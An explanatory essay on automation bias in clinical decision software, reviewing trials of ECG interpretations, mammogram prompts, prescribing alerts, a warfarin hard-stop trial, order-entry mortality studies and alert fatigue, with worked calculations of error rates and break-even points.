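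Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or diagnosis one hears, whoever supplies it. A referral letter that mentions pneumonia can anchor a doctor just as a computer's suggestion can. To separate anchoring from automation bias, researchers would have to present the same wrong suggestion to some doctors as a colleague's opinion and to others as a computer's. Most clinical experiments compare computer advice with no advice, so some of the commission errors they report may result from anchoring. Anchoring is a less likely explanation of omission errors, since a missing alert gives the doctor no starting point.

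Warranted reliance means following software as far as its accuracy on such cases justifies. If a program is right about 98 prescriptions in 100, and a doctor working without it is right about 90, she makes two errors instead of ten by always following it. Both are omission or commission errors, but always following the program was still a good policy unless a quick check would have caught them. A count of errors after wrong advice therefore can't show by itself that anyone relied on the software too much. Judging that also requires knowing how accurate the software was, which Goddard found that clinical studies rarely stated.

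### Errors with wrong advice and without it

The most direct way to measure automation bias is to give some clinicians wrong advice, give others none, and compare their errors. Electrocardiograms suit this method well because the machine that records the heart's electrical activity can also print its own interpretation beside the tracing. Researchers can then show the same tracing with a wrong interpretation or with none.

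*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviews research on the subject from several fields, with a focus on health care. The data are in Goddard's thesis. From 13,821 papers she kept 74 studies, including 30 in health care and 26 in aviation. Only four of the health care studies were similar enough to pool. Three concerned heart tracings, and in the fourth, nurses checked orders for children's drug infusions. The table shows how often clinicians made the same error as the computer.

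| Trial | With the computer's wrong output | Without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hillson (1995), heart tracings | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) |
| Tsai (2003), heart tracings | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) |
| Southern (2009), heart tracings | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) |
| Sowan (2006), infusion orders | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) |
| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) |

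Pooling the trials, Goddard estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Clinicians who saw the wrong output made the matching error 54% of the time, compared with 42% for clinicians who never saw it. The wrong output added about 12 wrong decisions per hundred. Reporting the 54% as the rate of automation bias would overstate it, because the other 42 errors per hundred would probably have happened anyway.

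The pooled estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Tsai's 360 readings came from only 30 doctors, but the analysis treated each reading as independent, which makes the interval too narrow. Sowan's trial also fits poorly with the rest because its nurses compared computer-generated orders with handwritten ones, so they failed to question an order rather than advice.

A wrong interpretation can also change treatment. In Southern's trial, 17 of 56 doctors who saw the wrong interpretation recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of 49 who did not see it. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of tracings that the computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases the patient received unnecessary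 drugs to control the rhythm or thin the blood. The study shows harm to patients, which a simulation can't do, but it doesn't show how many of these clinicians would have made the same mistake with an unlabelled tracing.

### Right answers changed to wrong ones

Researchers can also ask each clinician for an answer, show the advice and then ask again. A change from a right answer to a wrong one is strong evidence that the advice caused the error, because the clinician had just answered correctly without it. Goddard found four studies that reported such changes, in 6% to 11% of cases. In one, by Friedman and colleagues, clinicians who consulted the software changed from a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 12% of cases and from right to wrong in 6%, a net gain of 6 points. In another, by McKibbon and colleagues, the doctors chose their own electronic reference sources, so the information that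 misled them was not always advice about a particular patient.

Goddard then ran an experiment of this kind with family doctors, who prescribed for 20 invented patients. According to Patient Safety Solutions, advice improved the prescription in 13.1% of cases and made a correct prescription incorrect in 5.2%.

The 5.2% is not directly comparable with the 54% in the pooled trials because the denominators differ. Goddard set her simulated software to be right 70% of the time, so only about 30% of the cases came with wrong advice. If all the harmful changes followed wrong advice, they happened in about 17% of those cases. This figure still excludes cases in which the doctor was wrong from the start and the advice confirmed the error.

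The before-and-after method may also reduce the bias it is meant to measure, because it shows the advice late, as Oppenheim and colleagues recommended. In practice, many doctors see the alert or the computer's reading before they have formed an opinion. The method is also poorly suited to measuring omission errors, because when the program gives no advice, the doctor has no reason to revise her answer.

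### Older mammogram software

Older software for reading mammograms marks suspicious areas with a prompt. Readers can make both kinds of error, by accepting a false prompt or by missing a cancer that has no prompt. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making* describes an experiment in which a significant number of readers failed to act on abnormalities that the software had missed. When a mammogram was ambiguous, some also took the lack of a prompt as reassurance that they need not call the woman back.

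Other studies of software that marks images gave mixed results. Goddard lists four in which inaccurate software made readers miss more abnormalities and raise more false alarms. In four others, readers found more abnormalities but also raised more false alarms. A few studies found no automation bias at all, although the software made mistakes that readers could have followed. In one of these, Moberg and colleagues thought readers could easily dismiss the software's wrong marks because most were unlike the spots that mislead people. If that is right, the danger depends on how plausible the software's mistakes look to readers as well as how many it makes. Dratsch and colleagues later found large drops in accuracy when radiologists saw wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI product.

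### An experiment on prescribing

Drug interaction and allergy alerts are among the most common kinds of decision software, but Lyell and colleagues found no earlier study that had tested them for automation bias. They recruited 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student worked through nine invented cases in a simulated prescribing program. Each case gave a short history and a list of drugs to prescribe, exactly one of which was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated the danger as potentially lethal in one case, serious in five and significant in three.

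Three of each student's nine cases had no decision software. The researchers told the student this and advised using a drug reference built into the program to check for errors. In three other cases the software worked correctly and showed an alert only for the dangerous drug. In the remaining three it showed no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one. Students could respond to an alert by removing the drug or by giving a reason and prescribing it anyway. Each alert linked to the drug reference. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check them against the reference.

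Each group of three cases had one short case, one short case with an interruption, and one long case. The short cases listed three drugs and the long ones eight. The interruption was a dose calculation that the student had to finish before going on. The researchers randomly assigned cases to conditions and left out 62 cases in which the interruption never occurred.

| | No software | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
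|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cases analysed | 324 | 338 | 356 |
| Prescribed the dangerous drug | 159 (49.1%) | 28 (8.3%) | 277 (77.8%) |
| Withheld a safe drug that the false alert named, or its counterpart | 24 (7.4%) | 18 (5.3%) | 229 (64.3%) |
| Other prescribing errors | 137 | 86 | 91 |
| All errors | 320 | 132 | 597 |

Correct alerts reduced the proportion of cases in which students prescribed the dangerous drug from about half to one in twelve. When students overrode a correct alert, they often cited the condition the drug was meant to treat or said that the patient usually took it.

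Students did much worse when the software failed than they did without it. Lyell and colleagues write that students missed "28.7% more" prescribing errors, but this is a difference in percentage points, from 49.1% to 77.8%. In relative terms, students missed 58% more. The "56.9% more" safe drugs that they withheld after a false alert is also a percentage-point difference. That rate rose almost ninefold, from 7.4% to 64.3%. The paper's figures for all errors, a fall of 58.8% with correct alerts and a rise of 86.6% with incorrect ones, are relative changes, so a reader who compares them directly with the percentage-point figures will underestimate how strongly the false alerts affected students.

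Automation bias can also deprive a patient of treatment. Students withheld a drug the patient needed in nearly two thirds of the cases where the software wrongly warned against it, although the reference that would have shown the warning was wrong was one click away.

#### How far the result applies

The students had little experience of prescribing, and only seven of the 120 had any training in electronic prescribing systems. In Goddard's review, less experienced users tended to follow wrong advice more often but also gained the most from software overall. Experienced doctors might therefore benefit less from correct advice and be misled less by wrong advice. The students may also have been less careful than they would be on a ward, because no real patient could be harmed.

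The software failed in half of the cases where it was switched on, far more often than anyone would accept in practice. This matters when judging the students, who had heard that the alerts were highly accurate. If the alerts had been that accurate, much of the students' trust would have been warranted, but they still ignored the instruction to check every time.

A more serious limit is that whenever the software failed, it both missed the dangerous drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one. Students who removed the safe drug may have thought they had solved the problem and stopped looking. The 77.8% is therefore the rate of missed dangers when a missing alert is combined with a false one, and a missing alert alone might have misled fewer students.

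### When alerts prevent more errors than they cause

Lyell's totals allow a rough estimate of how often software can fail before it does more harm than good. If the three conditions are taken as equal in size, correct alerts save 320 − 132 = 188 errors, and incorrect alerts add 597 − 320 = 277. Let *w* be the share of cases in which the software is wrong. It lowers the total number of errors as long as

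188 × (1 − *w*) > 277 × *w*,

which means that *w* must be below 188/(188 + 277), or about 40%.

However, the conditions had slightly different numbers of cases, and dividing each total by its number of cases raises the break-even point to about 46%. The totals also include errors unrelated to the alerts, mostly slips in copying out the prescription. These were more common without software, either by chance or because students worked differently without it. Leaving them out lowers the break-even point to about 33%. The estimate is therefore somewhere between a third and a half, and a program that failed in one case in twenty would be well below the break-even point.

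The sum gives every error the same weight, though, so a missed lethal interaction counts as much as a withheld travel-sickness tablet. If only missed dangers mattered, the software would reduce errors overall until it was wrong in about 59% of cases. It would have almost no benefit if only withheld drugs mattered, because students without software rarely withheld the safe drug and correct alerts made no clear difference to how often they did.

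Trust also changes with experience, but the calculation assumes that students would respond to each failure the same way however rare failures were. Lyell and colleagues cite research showing that people are worse at catching the failures of highly accurate systems. Even if every student had fallen for both failures every time, though, the break-even point, again leaving out the unrelated slips, would drop only to about 23%. More trust would make each failure more dangerous to the patient, but on these figures it would not make a program that rarely fails cause more errors than it prevents.

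The assumption that matters most for real wards is that every case contained a dangerous drug, because most real prescriptions don't. If only one list of drugs in fifty contained a danger, the benefit per list would shrink greatly because correct alerts would have far fewer errors to prevent. The harm from false alerts would not shrink greatly, since they can appear on any list. The break-even point would then be much lower than 40%.

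### What the students looked up

The simulated program also recorded which pages of the drug reference each student opened and for how long. These records allow a third measure of automation bias, how much verification clinicians skip. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) analysed the records from each student's six uninterrupted cases.

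| | No software | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opened the reference for the dangerous drug | 47.1% | 44.2% | 15.4% |
| Prescribed it after opening the reference | 35.4% | 7.5% | 45.9% |
| Prescribed it without opening the reference | 57.5% | 9.0% | 82.8% |

When the software failed to flag the dangerous drug, only about one student in six or seven looked it up, compared with nearly half of the students who had no software. Students with the software still looked up the safe drug named in the false alert in 48.9% of cases, so the software seems to have changed which drug they checked.

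Students who looked up the wrongly flagged drug withheld it less often than those who did not (45.9% versus 82.8%), but nearly half still withheld it even though the page they had opened contradicted the alert. Research on pilots and process control has found the same pattern, which psychologists call "looking but not seeing". Students who avoided errors also spent a larger share of their time on the reference than students who made them.

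Skipped lookups explain only part of the harm. Students who received incorrect alerts prescribed the dangerous drug in 77% of cases, compared with 47% for students without software. If the two groups had differed only in how often they looked up the drug, the students with incorrect alerts would have prescribed it in about 54% of cases. By this rough estimate, fewer lookups account for about 7 of the 30 extra percentage points. Most of the rest arises because, among students who did not open the reference, those with incorrect alerts were less likely to spot the danger from their own knowledge than those without software. This is the other half of Mosier and Skitka's definition, in which automation replaces thinking as well as searching.

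Lyell and colleagues consider it very likely that reduced checking caused the errors. The same students checked the dangerous drug less when software was present but silent, which supports this explanation. The comparison between students who checked and those who didn't is weaker evidence, because students decided for themselves whether to check. Those who did may have been more careful or may already have suspected the drug. Experiments that prompted people to verify have had little success, so getting people to check more may be difficult or may help less than these figures suggest.

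The rate of skipped checks and the rate of wrong decisions also measure different things, so they will differ even in the same experiment, and neither can replace the other. A student who skips the reference has relied on the software but makes no error if they happen to know that the drug is dangerous. Another student may read the right page and still make an error by following the alert.

### The dispute over workload

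Many researchers expect automation bias to grow when clinicians are overloaded, because a tired or busy person has more reason to take a shortcut. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* makes this argument for medicine, where many things compete for a clinician's working memory. The older view in aviation research was that automation bias arises only when people do several tasks at once.

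The students in Lyell's study did one task at a time and still showed plenty of automation bias, which counts against the older view that it depends on multitasking. Longer cases and interruptions made no clear difference to how often they made errors by following the software. Goddard's experiment with family doctors also found that harder cases did not lead to more commission errors. Her review includes a study by Xu and colleagues in which people did better on harder trials, perhaps because the difficulty made them look more closely, but also work suggesting that time pressure makes people more likely to follow a computer's advice.

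The prescribing experiment was a weak test of workload. Students with no software missed the danger about as often in the short cases (45.8%) as in the long ones (48.3%), so the long cases may not have been much harder. Lyell and colleagues also note that half-finished orders stayed on the screen during an interruption, which made it easy to resume the task.

The records of reference use do show some effect of case length. Students who used the reference spent 33.6% of their time on it in short cases and 19.5% in long ones. The median short case took under three minutes and the median long one about five and a half, so these students read for roughly a minute in both, even though short cases had three drugs and long ones had eight. Yet students were about as likely to open the page for the dangerous drug in long cases as in short ones. They seem to have handled the longer lists by reading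 less about each drug.

In a separate analysis of the same experiment, students who missed dangerous drugs reported less mental effort than those who caught them. Their low effort may be a result of relying on the software, since a student who leaves the checking to it will find the case easy. The finding therefore doesn't rule out the theory that overload causes automation bias. A demanding workload could still lead a doctor to start relying on software, which would then reduce the effort the doctor puts in. To test this, researchers would have to impose the pressures of a ward, whereas the students in this experiment had no time limit and no other patient waiting.

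## How reliance on software delays or prevents treatment

Automation bias can leave a patient untreated, as it did in the simulation when Lyell's students withheld safe drugs because of false alerts. The argument that it also does so in practice has three premises:

1. Software makes clinicians check less, even when it shows no alert.
2. When the software is wrong, the clinician's decision tends to follow it.
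3. Some of the software's errors favour doing nothing.

If all three are true, reliance on software delays or prevents some treatment that patients need. They do not establish how often this happens or whether software prevents more missed treatment than it causes.

### Objections to the premises

The records of what Lyell's students looked up don't settle whether relying on software made them check less, because every missing alert came with a false one that may have redirected their checking instead of reducing it. A cleaner test would use software that shows nothing at all. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment that comes close, with a program that withheld its output when it was likely to be wrong. Withholding the output prevented much of the harm from bad advice, but clinicians also missed more true cases. They may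 have taken the lack of output as a sign that nothing was wrong, but the additional misses alone don't show that they checked less.

The same experiment gives some support to the claim that clinicians' decisions follow wrong output. When the AI was inaccurate, clinicians made the right diagnosis 53% of the time with its output and 63% of the time without it. Most of the errors would probably have happened anyway, as in Goddard's pooled trials, but that explanation is less convincing when a clinician drops a correct answer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which wrong computer prompts made readers miss cancers that they had identified correctly without help.

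Some software errors favour doing nothing, although much decision software errs in the other direction because its designers prefer false alarms to missed cases. Computer readings of heart tracings (ECGs) provide examples. *Computer interpreted ECGs sometimes miss acute coronary occlusion* describes a review of emergency patients at two teaching hospitals from 2016 to 2022. The computer had labelled the first tracing "normal" or "otherwise normal" for 16 (4%) of the 394 patients whose heart attack needed an urgent procedure to open an artery. Emergency doctors recognised the danger at once in more than a third of the tracings labelled normal, and those patients had their blood flow restored sooner.

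In these cases the software failed to flag a heart attack, but they don't prove that its label caused the delays when doctors also missed the heart attack at first. The tracings that doctors caught may have been easier to read, and nobody tested how doctors read the same tracings without the label. On the other hand, the review included only patients for whom someone eventually called the emergency heart team, so it could not count patients whose heart attacks everyone missed.

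*Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG* offers evidence that reduced checking can be safe. None of the patients whose tracing at emergency triage the computer had called normal turned out to have this kind of heart attack. The study concludes that such tracings can wait until a doctor sees the patient, which would save doctors many interruptions. The two findings are compatible because few people who get a tracing at triage are having this kind of heart attack. If 10 in 1,000 were, a program that missed 4% of them would miss one patient in 2,500. The triage study was too small to rule out such a rate, because its margin of error allows up to 4 missed heart attacks per 1,000 normal labels.

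### Unaided clinicians miss a great deal too

Even if all three premises hold, patients may still be better off with the software, because clinicians without it also overlook problems. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a study of older mammogram software, used 120 mammograms that had originally been read as negative. Cancer was found in 31 of the women before their next screening. The software marked the cancer site in only 16 of these cases. Nineteen radiologists nevertheless identified cancers in 42.1% of readings with the software, compared with 32.2% without it. They also recalled more women who had no cancer (23.9% compared with 16.9%).

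More recent evidence on lung scans is similar. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis, found that readers detected more lung nodules with AI than without it, but could not determine how many extra false alarms resulted.

Software that helps patients on average can still harm some of them. *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* concludes that its software helped physicians find lung cancers. It also shows an X-ray on which a physician had found the cancer but changed the answer after the software failed to mark it. In a clinic, the software would have delayed that patient's treatment, even though it would have led to earlier treatment for others. A hospital deciding whether to buy the program should look at the net effect, but one that wants to make the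 program safer also needs to know how such errors arise.

### Four routes to missed or late treatment

Software can delay or prevent treatment in four ways, and not all of them involve automation bias or clinical inertia. The table uses the strict sense of inertia, in which the clinician has recognised the problem.

| Route | What happens | Problem recognised? | Inertia in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
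| Wrong silence | The software shows no warning, and nobody treats the patient | No | No |
| False warning | The software wrongly warns against a needed drug, and the doctor withholds it | Yes | Yes, if she gives nothing suitable instead |
| Wrong block | A rule that suits most patients stops an order that this patient needs | Yes | Only if the doctor could get the drug another way and gives up |
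| Slow system | The doctor chooses the right drug, but ordering it takes too long | Yes | No |

When software fails to flag a problem, it can lead the doctor to make an omission error. If the doctor never noticed the problem, the failure to treat it is not clinical inertia in the strict sense. The physician who found the lung cancer and then dropped the diagnosis is a borderline case, because the physician recognised the problem at first but no longer believed in it when the time came to act.

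A doctor who follows a false warning makes a commission error. She has usually recognised the illness, because she was already ordering a drug for it. If she cancels the order and prescribes nothing else, the result meets the strict definition of inertia. But unlike the soft reasons that Phillips and colleagues described, her reason is specific, though false. Reminding her that the patient needs treatment would do little good unless someone also corrected the alert.

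A doctor may know that the software is wrong to block a drug and still be unable to order it, and a slow system may delay treatment without giving any wrong advice. Neither problem requires anyone to trust the computer too much. All four routes to delayed or missed treatment can look the same in the medical record, which shows an untreated problem or a late dose, so a count of such cases cannot by itself measure automation bias.

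### What the absence of an alert is worth

False reassurance occurs when a doctor becomes less concerned about a patient because the software gave no warning or a low score. Being somewhat less concerned is justified, since a decent program is less likely to flag a healthy patient than a sick one. How much less depends on the program's accuracy and on how worried the doctor was beforehand.

Suppose an image reader marks half of the chest X-rays that show pneumonia (a sensitivity of 50%) and leaves 90% of the others unmarked (a specificity of 90%). The figures are invented. With *p* for the patient's risk before the doctor sees the output, Bayes' rule gives the risk after the program marks nothing:

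risk = *p* × (1 − sensitivity) / (*p* × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity).

A young man comes in with what looks like a cold, and the doctor puts his risk of pneumonia at 5%. If the program marks nothing, his risk falls to

0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.025/0.880, or 2.8%.

The doctor then sees an older woman with a fever, a fast pulse and a crackling sound in one lung, and puts her risk at 40%. If the program marks nothing on her X-ray either, her risk falls to

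0.40 × 0.5 / (0.40 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.9) = 0.20/0.74, or 27%.

Among 100 patients like her, 40 have pneumonia, and the program misses 20 of them. It also leaves the X-rays of 54 of the 60 patients without pneumonia unmarked. The doctor therefore sees 74 unmarked X-rays, 20 of them from patients with pneumonia.

Neither patient's X-ray is marked, but sending the man home would be reasonable, while sending the woman home would be dangerous. If the doctor's estimate of the woman's risk drops from 40% to 27%, the doctor's reliance on the software is warranted, but a drop to 5% would be false reassurance. The same calculation applies to a low warning score on a hospital ward.

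An X-ray that such a program leaves unmarked should rarely change the decision to treat. Suppose the doctor would give antibiotics whenever the risk of pneumonia is above 10%. The young man was below that threshold before the X-ray, and the woman is above it even after an unmarked one. An unmarked X-ray moves a patient from above the threshold to below it only if the starting risk was between 10% and about 17%. For everyone else, the doctor should do what she would have done without the program.

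The calculation can also overstate how much an unmarked X-ray lowers the woman's risk. It assumes that the program's sensitivity is the same for every patient, but a very sick woman may be unable to stand for a clear X-ray, and the program may miss more on a blurred image. It also assumes that the doctor formed her estimate without the X-ray. If she has already looked at it and seen nothing, the lack of a mark partly repeats what she knows. If the program never analysed the image, the woman's risk is still 40%.

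### A trial of a hard stop

The clearest evidence of harm when software wrongly blocks a prescription comes from a randomised trial that Brian Strom and colleagues ran at two Philadelphia hospitals and published in 2010. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom called the interaction "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system.

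Pharmacists at the main hospital already telephoned clinicians who ordered the two drugs together, but some clinicians kept ordering them. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the alert that the researchers built to prevent this. It stopped the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could bypass it by calling the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. The researchers called the alert a "nearly" hard stop because the second option did not involve a third party. Clinicians used that option for only seven alerts.

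The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the alert or to the usual phone call from a pharmacist, and analysed 1,971 of them, nearly all doctors in training. Over six months these clinicians wrote 8,826 orders for one drug or the other. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that 437 alerts fired and that the researchers counted 342 of them as separate events. In the comparison group, the program recorded when the alert would have fired but did not show it.

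| | Hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alerts, shown or only recorded | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not ordered again within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Drug ordered again within 10 minutes | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians with the hard stop were "88% less likely" to order the drug again, but that figure describes the odds after statistical adjustment. Repeat orders fell by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%, which is still a large effect for an alert. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the groups still differed at the end.

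The hospital's ethics board at first doubted that the trial was ethical, because the comparison group seemed so obviously worse off without the alert. It allowed the trial on condition that the researchers checked for unintended effects every month. They found four in the hard-stop group. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient did not get it as protection against infection. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The board then ended the trial a few weeks early.

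The wording of the alert may help explain the warfarin delays. It included an exception for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic, but not for those who urgently needed warfarin. When a clinician tried to add warfarin for someone on the antibiotic, the only instruction was to discontinue the antibiotic. The clinician could still phone the pharmacist, but nothing on the screen indicated that this would help.

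#### Whether the hard stop harmed anyone

Penn Medicine stated that none of the four patients came to harm, but according to Fierce Healthcare, Strom told the *Wall Street Journal*'s Health Blog that "putting it in place actually hurt people". The records contain no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, so the university's statement is correct if harm means a detectable injury. Strom's statement is easier to defend if it means that patients went without drugs they needed and ran an unnecessary risk. The lack of a detected injury in only four patients is weak evidence that such delays are safe, because a patient can miss three days of warfarin and avoid a clot by chance.

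The trial included nearly 2,000 clinicians, but the alerts in the hard-stop group concerned only 52 patients. Four of those patients, or about one in 13, had a delayed or missed treatment. The trial does not show how many similar delays happened under usual practice, because the researchers counted only those that the alert had probably or definitely caused.

If a clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes, the researchers also counted this as the desired response, even if the patient needed the drug. A hard stop that kept a patient from a necessary antibiotic could therefore improve the trial's result. The trial did not establish how many patients the alert had saved from bleeding, and Strom and Schinnar accept that they could not tell whether the alert's benefits outweighed its harms.

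It is also unclear how much automation bias contributed. A clinician who believed the word "prohibited" and stopped considering the patient's need made a commission error, but one who knew the patient needed the drug and put off the phone call during a busy shift did not. Orders alone do not show which of these happened. After the trial, the hospitals relied on a call from a pharmacist when someone ordered both drugs. About 300 patients a year still received the combination, some for good reasons, such as an HIV infection.

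### Delay without automation bias

Computerised order entry can delay treatment even when nobody follows bad advice. The best-known evidence is from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which introduced a commercial order-entry system in October 2002. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (2005), Han, Carcillo and colleagues studied 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals for specialised care. Deaths rose from 39 of 1,394 children (2.80%) in the 13 months before the change to 36 of 548 (6.57%) in the five months after it, when about 15 deaths would have been expected at the earlier rate. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the two groups, the odds of death were still 3.28 times as high after the change (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

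Two later studies of children's hospitals found no such rise in deaths. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) compared deaths in a Seattle children's intensive care unit over the 13 months before and after the switch to computerized order entry. Longhurst and colleagues compared deaths across the whole of Stanford's children's hospital, using nearly 100,000 discharges between 2001 and 2009. According to Stanford Medicine (2010), the system was associated with a 20% fall in mortality, or about 36 fewer deaths in 18 months.

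| Hospital | Patients | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pittsburgh | Children from other hospitals | 2.80% | 6.57% |
| Seattle | All children in intensive care | 4.22% | 3.46% |
| Seattle | Those from other hospitals | 9.6% | 6.29% |
| Stanford | Whole hospital | – | 20% lower |

Both decreases in Seattle could be due to chance. Only 284 of the Seattle patients came from other hospitals, too few to rule out a moderate increase among them.

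The results differ partly because the studies included different patients. A child transferred from another hospital in critical condition may need several drugs within minutes, so a short delay matters more than for most of the children in Stanford's count. Even the transferred children differed between Pittsburgh and Seattle, as little more than half of Pittsburgh's went to intensive care, compared with all of Seattle's. Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, call the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies "almost non-comparable" for reasons like these.

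The way each hospital introduced its system probably mattered even more. Pittsburgh switched the whole hospital over in six days. Staff could no longer enter orders for a child until the child had arrived and registered. The hospital also moved its medicines from satellite pharmacies to a central one. In *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006), Han's co-author Joseph Carcillo says that orders for a child entering intensive care could take 10 to 20 clicks, where a written order had taken seconds. While a pharmacist was processing one order, the doctor could not add another. Before the change, a nurse could fetch an urgent drug from a dispensing machine near the bed, but afterwards the drug had to go through the computer first.

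Before Seattle installed the same system, its leaders worked with Pittsburgh's leaders to find out what had gone wrong there. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (2011), they prepared standard sets of orders to save time, kept a way to get emergency drugs outside the system, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* reports that Stanford's hospital tracked deaths throughout its project because of what had happened in Pittsburgh.

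None of the three studies can show that the software itself raised or lowered mortality, because each compared one period with another and other things changed in between. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues point out in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (2006) that Pittsburgh changed its registration rules, pharmacy and staff roles along with the software. According to The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006), Han and colleagues acknowledged that their design could not establish cause and effect. They did address one alternative explanation, that more children die in winter, by comparing the same five months of the year, and the rise remained. Longhurst was equally cautious about Stanford's fall in deaths, because the hospital had also introduced rapid response teams and changed its intensive care staffing. The estimated fall was 20%, with an uncertainty range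 of 0.8% to 40%.

In *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system*, Al-Dorzi, Tamim and colleagues (2011) studied 2,536 patients in an adult intensive care unit in Riyadh and found that mortality did not differ after the unit introduced computerized ordering, once they adjusted for differences between patients. The unit had spent a year preparing and had converted paper order sets that were already good. A hospital with well-organised paper orders may have little to gain from the change. However, the study could reliably detect only a change in mortality of about five percentage points or more, so it may have missed a smaller effect.

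If Pittsburgh's system contributed to the deaths, it probably did so by delaying treatment. This would be neither automation bias nor clinical inertia, because the doctors knew the children were very ill and were trying to treat them. Teaching the doctors to question the computer's advice would not have got the drugs to the children any sooner.

The most direct measure of this kind of delay is the time from the doctor's decision to the first dose. Longhurst reported that urgent drugs at Stanford reached patients 20% faster after the change, measured from the order to the dose. But if that measurement starts only when the doctor has finished entering the order, it leaves out the time spent on the 10 to 20 clicks that Carcillo complained about.

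## Alert fatigue and the dismissal of correct warnings

Lyell's students often followed false alerts, but working doctors dismiss most of the alerts they see, including some correct ones. A clinician overrides an alert by proceeding despite it, for example by prescribing a drug after the software has warned about an interaction. Alert fatigue is a decline in clinicians' response to alerts after they have seen many useless ones. Fatigue is only one possible reason for an override. A doctor on her first day with the software may read an alert and override it because she has information about the patient that the software lacks.

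*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that software at two Saudi hospitals raised 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Clinicians overrode 95% of alerts across inpatients and outpatients.

### How many overrides are mistakes

Two recent reviews pooled studies of drug interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) reports that doctors override 90% of them. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) found a rate of 79.8% in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. The studies they pooled had rates from 55% to 96%, so the average is a poor guide to the rate at any one hospital.

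The records behind these rates can overstate or understate how often doctors override alerts. Some of the doctors who overrode the kidney disease alert tested by Samal and colleagues probably ordered the treatment later. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, many doctors dropped an order after an alert and then entered it again, so the researchers counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override.

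An override is a mistake only if the alert was right for that patient. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most alerts were correct in content, but many did not matter for the patient. A warning that two drugs interact can be true but useless for someone who has taken both for years with regular blood tests.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides. In the studies that checked patients' records, reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. For interaction alerts alone, the range was 0% to 95%. The quality of doctors does not differ that much between hospitals, so much of the spread must come from differences in the alerts and in the reviewers' criteria. Doctors' stated reasons don't settle whether an override was appropriate either,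 since one of the most common is just "will monitor".

Doctors can override most alerts and still make few mistakes. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a German-language review, intensive care doctors override about 90% of interaction alerts, and 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. On those figures, doctors wrongly dismiss about 14 of every 100 alerts. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports a lower override rate, 78%, for alerts about drugs that are risky for patients with poor kidney function, but reviewers judged only 29% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. If the sample was typical, doctors wrongly dismissed about 55 of every 100 alerts.

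### Too many alerts or too many useless ones

Alert fatigue could arise from overload, when a clinician receives more alerts than she has time to sort and misses the useful ones. It could also arise from learning, when she finds that alerts are seldom useful and stops expecting them to be. If a hospital switched off half of its alerts at random, an overloaded clinician should respond better to the remainder, but one who has learned that nine in ten alerts are useless should not, because the proportion of useless alerts would stay the same.

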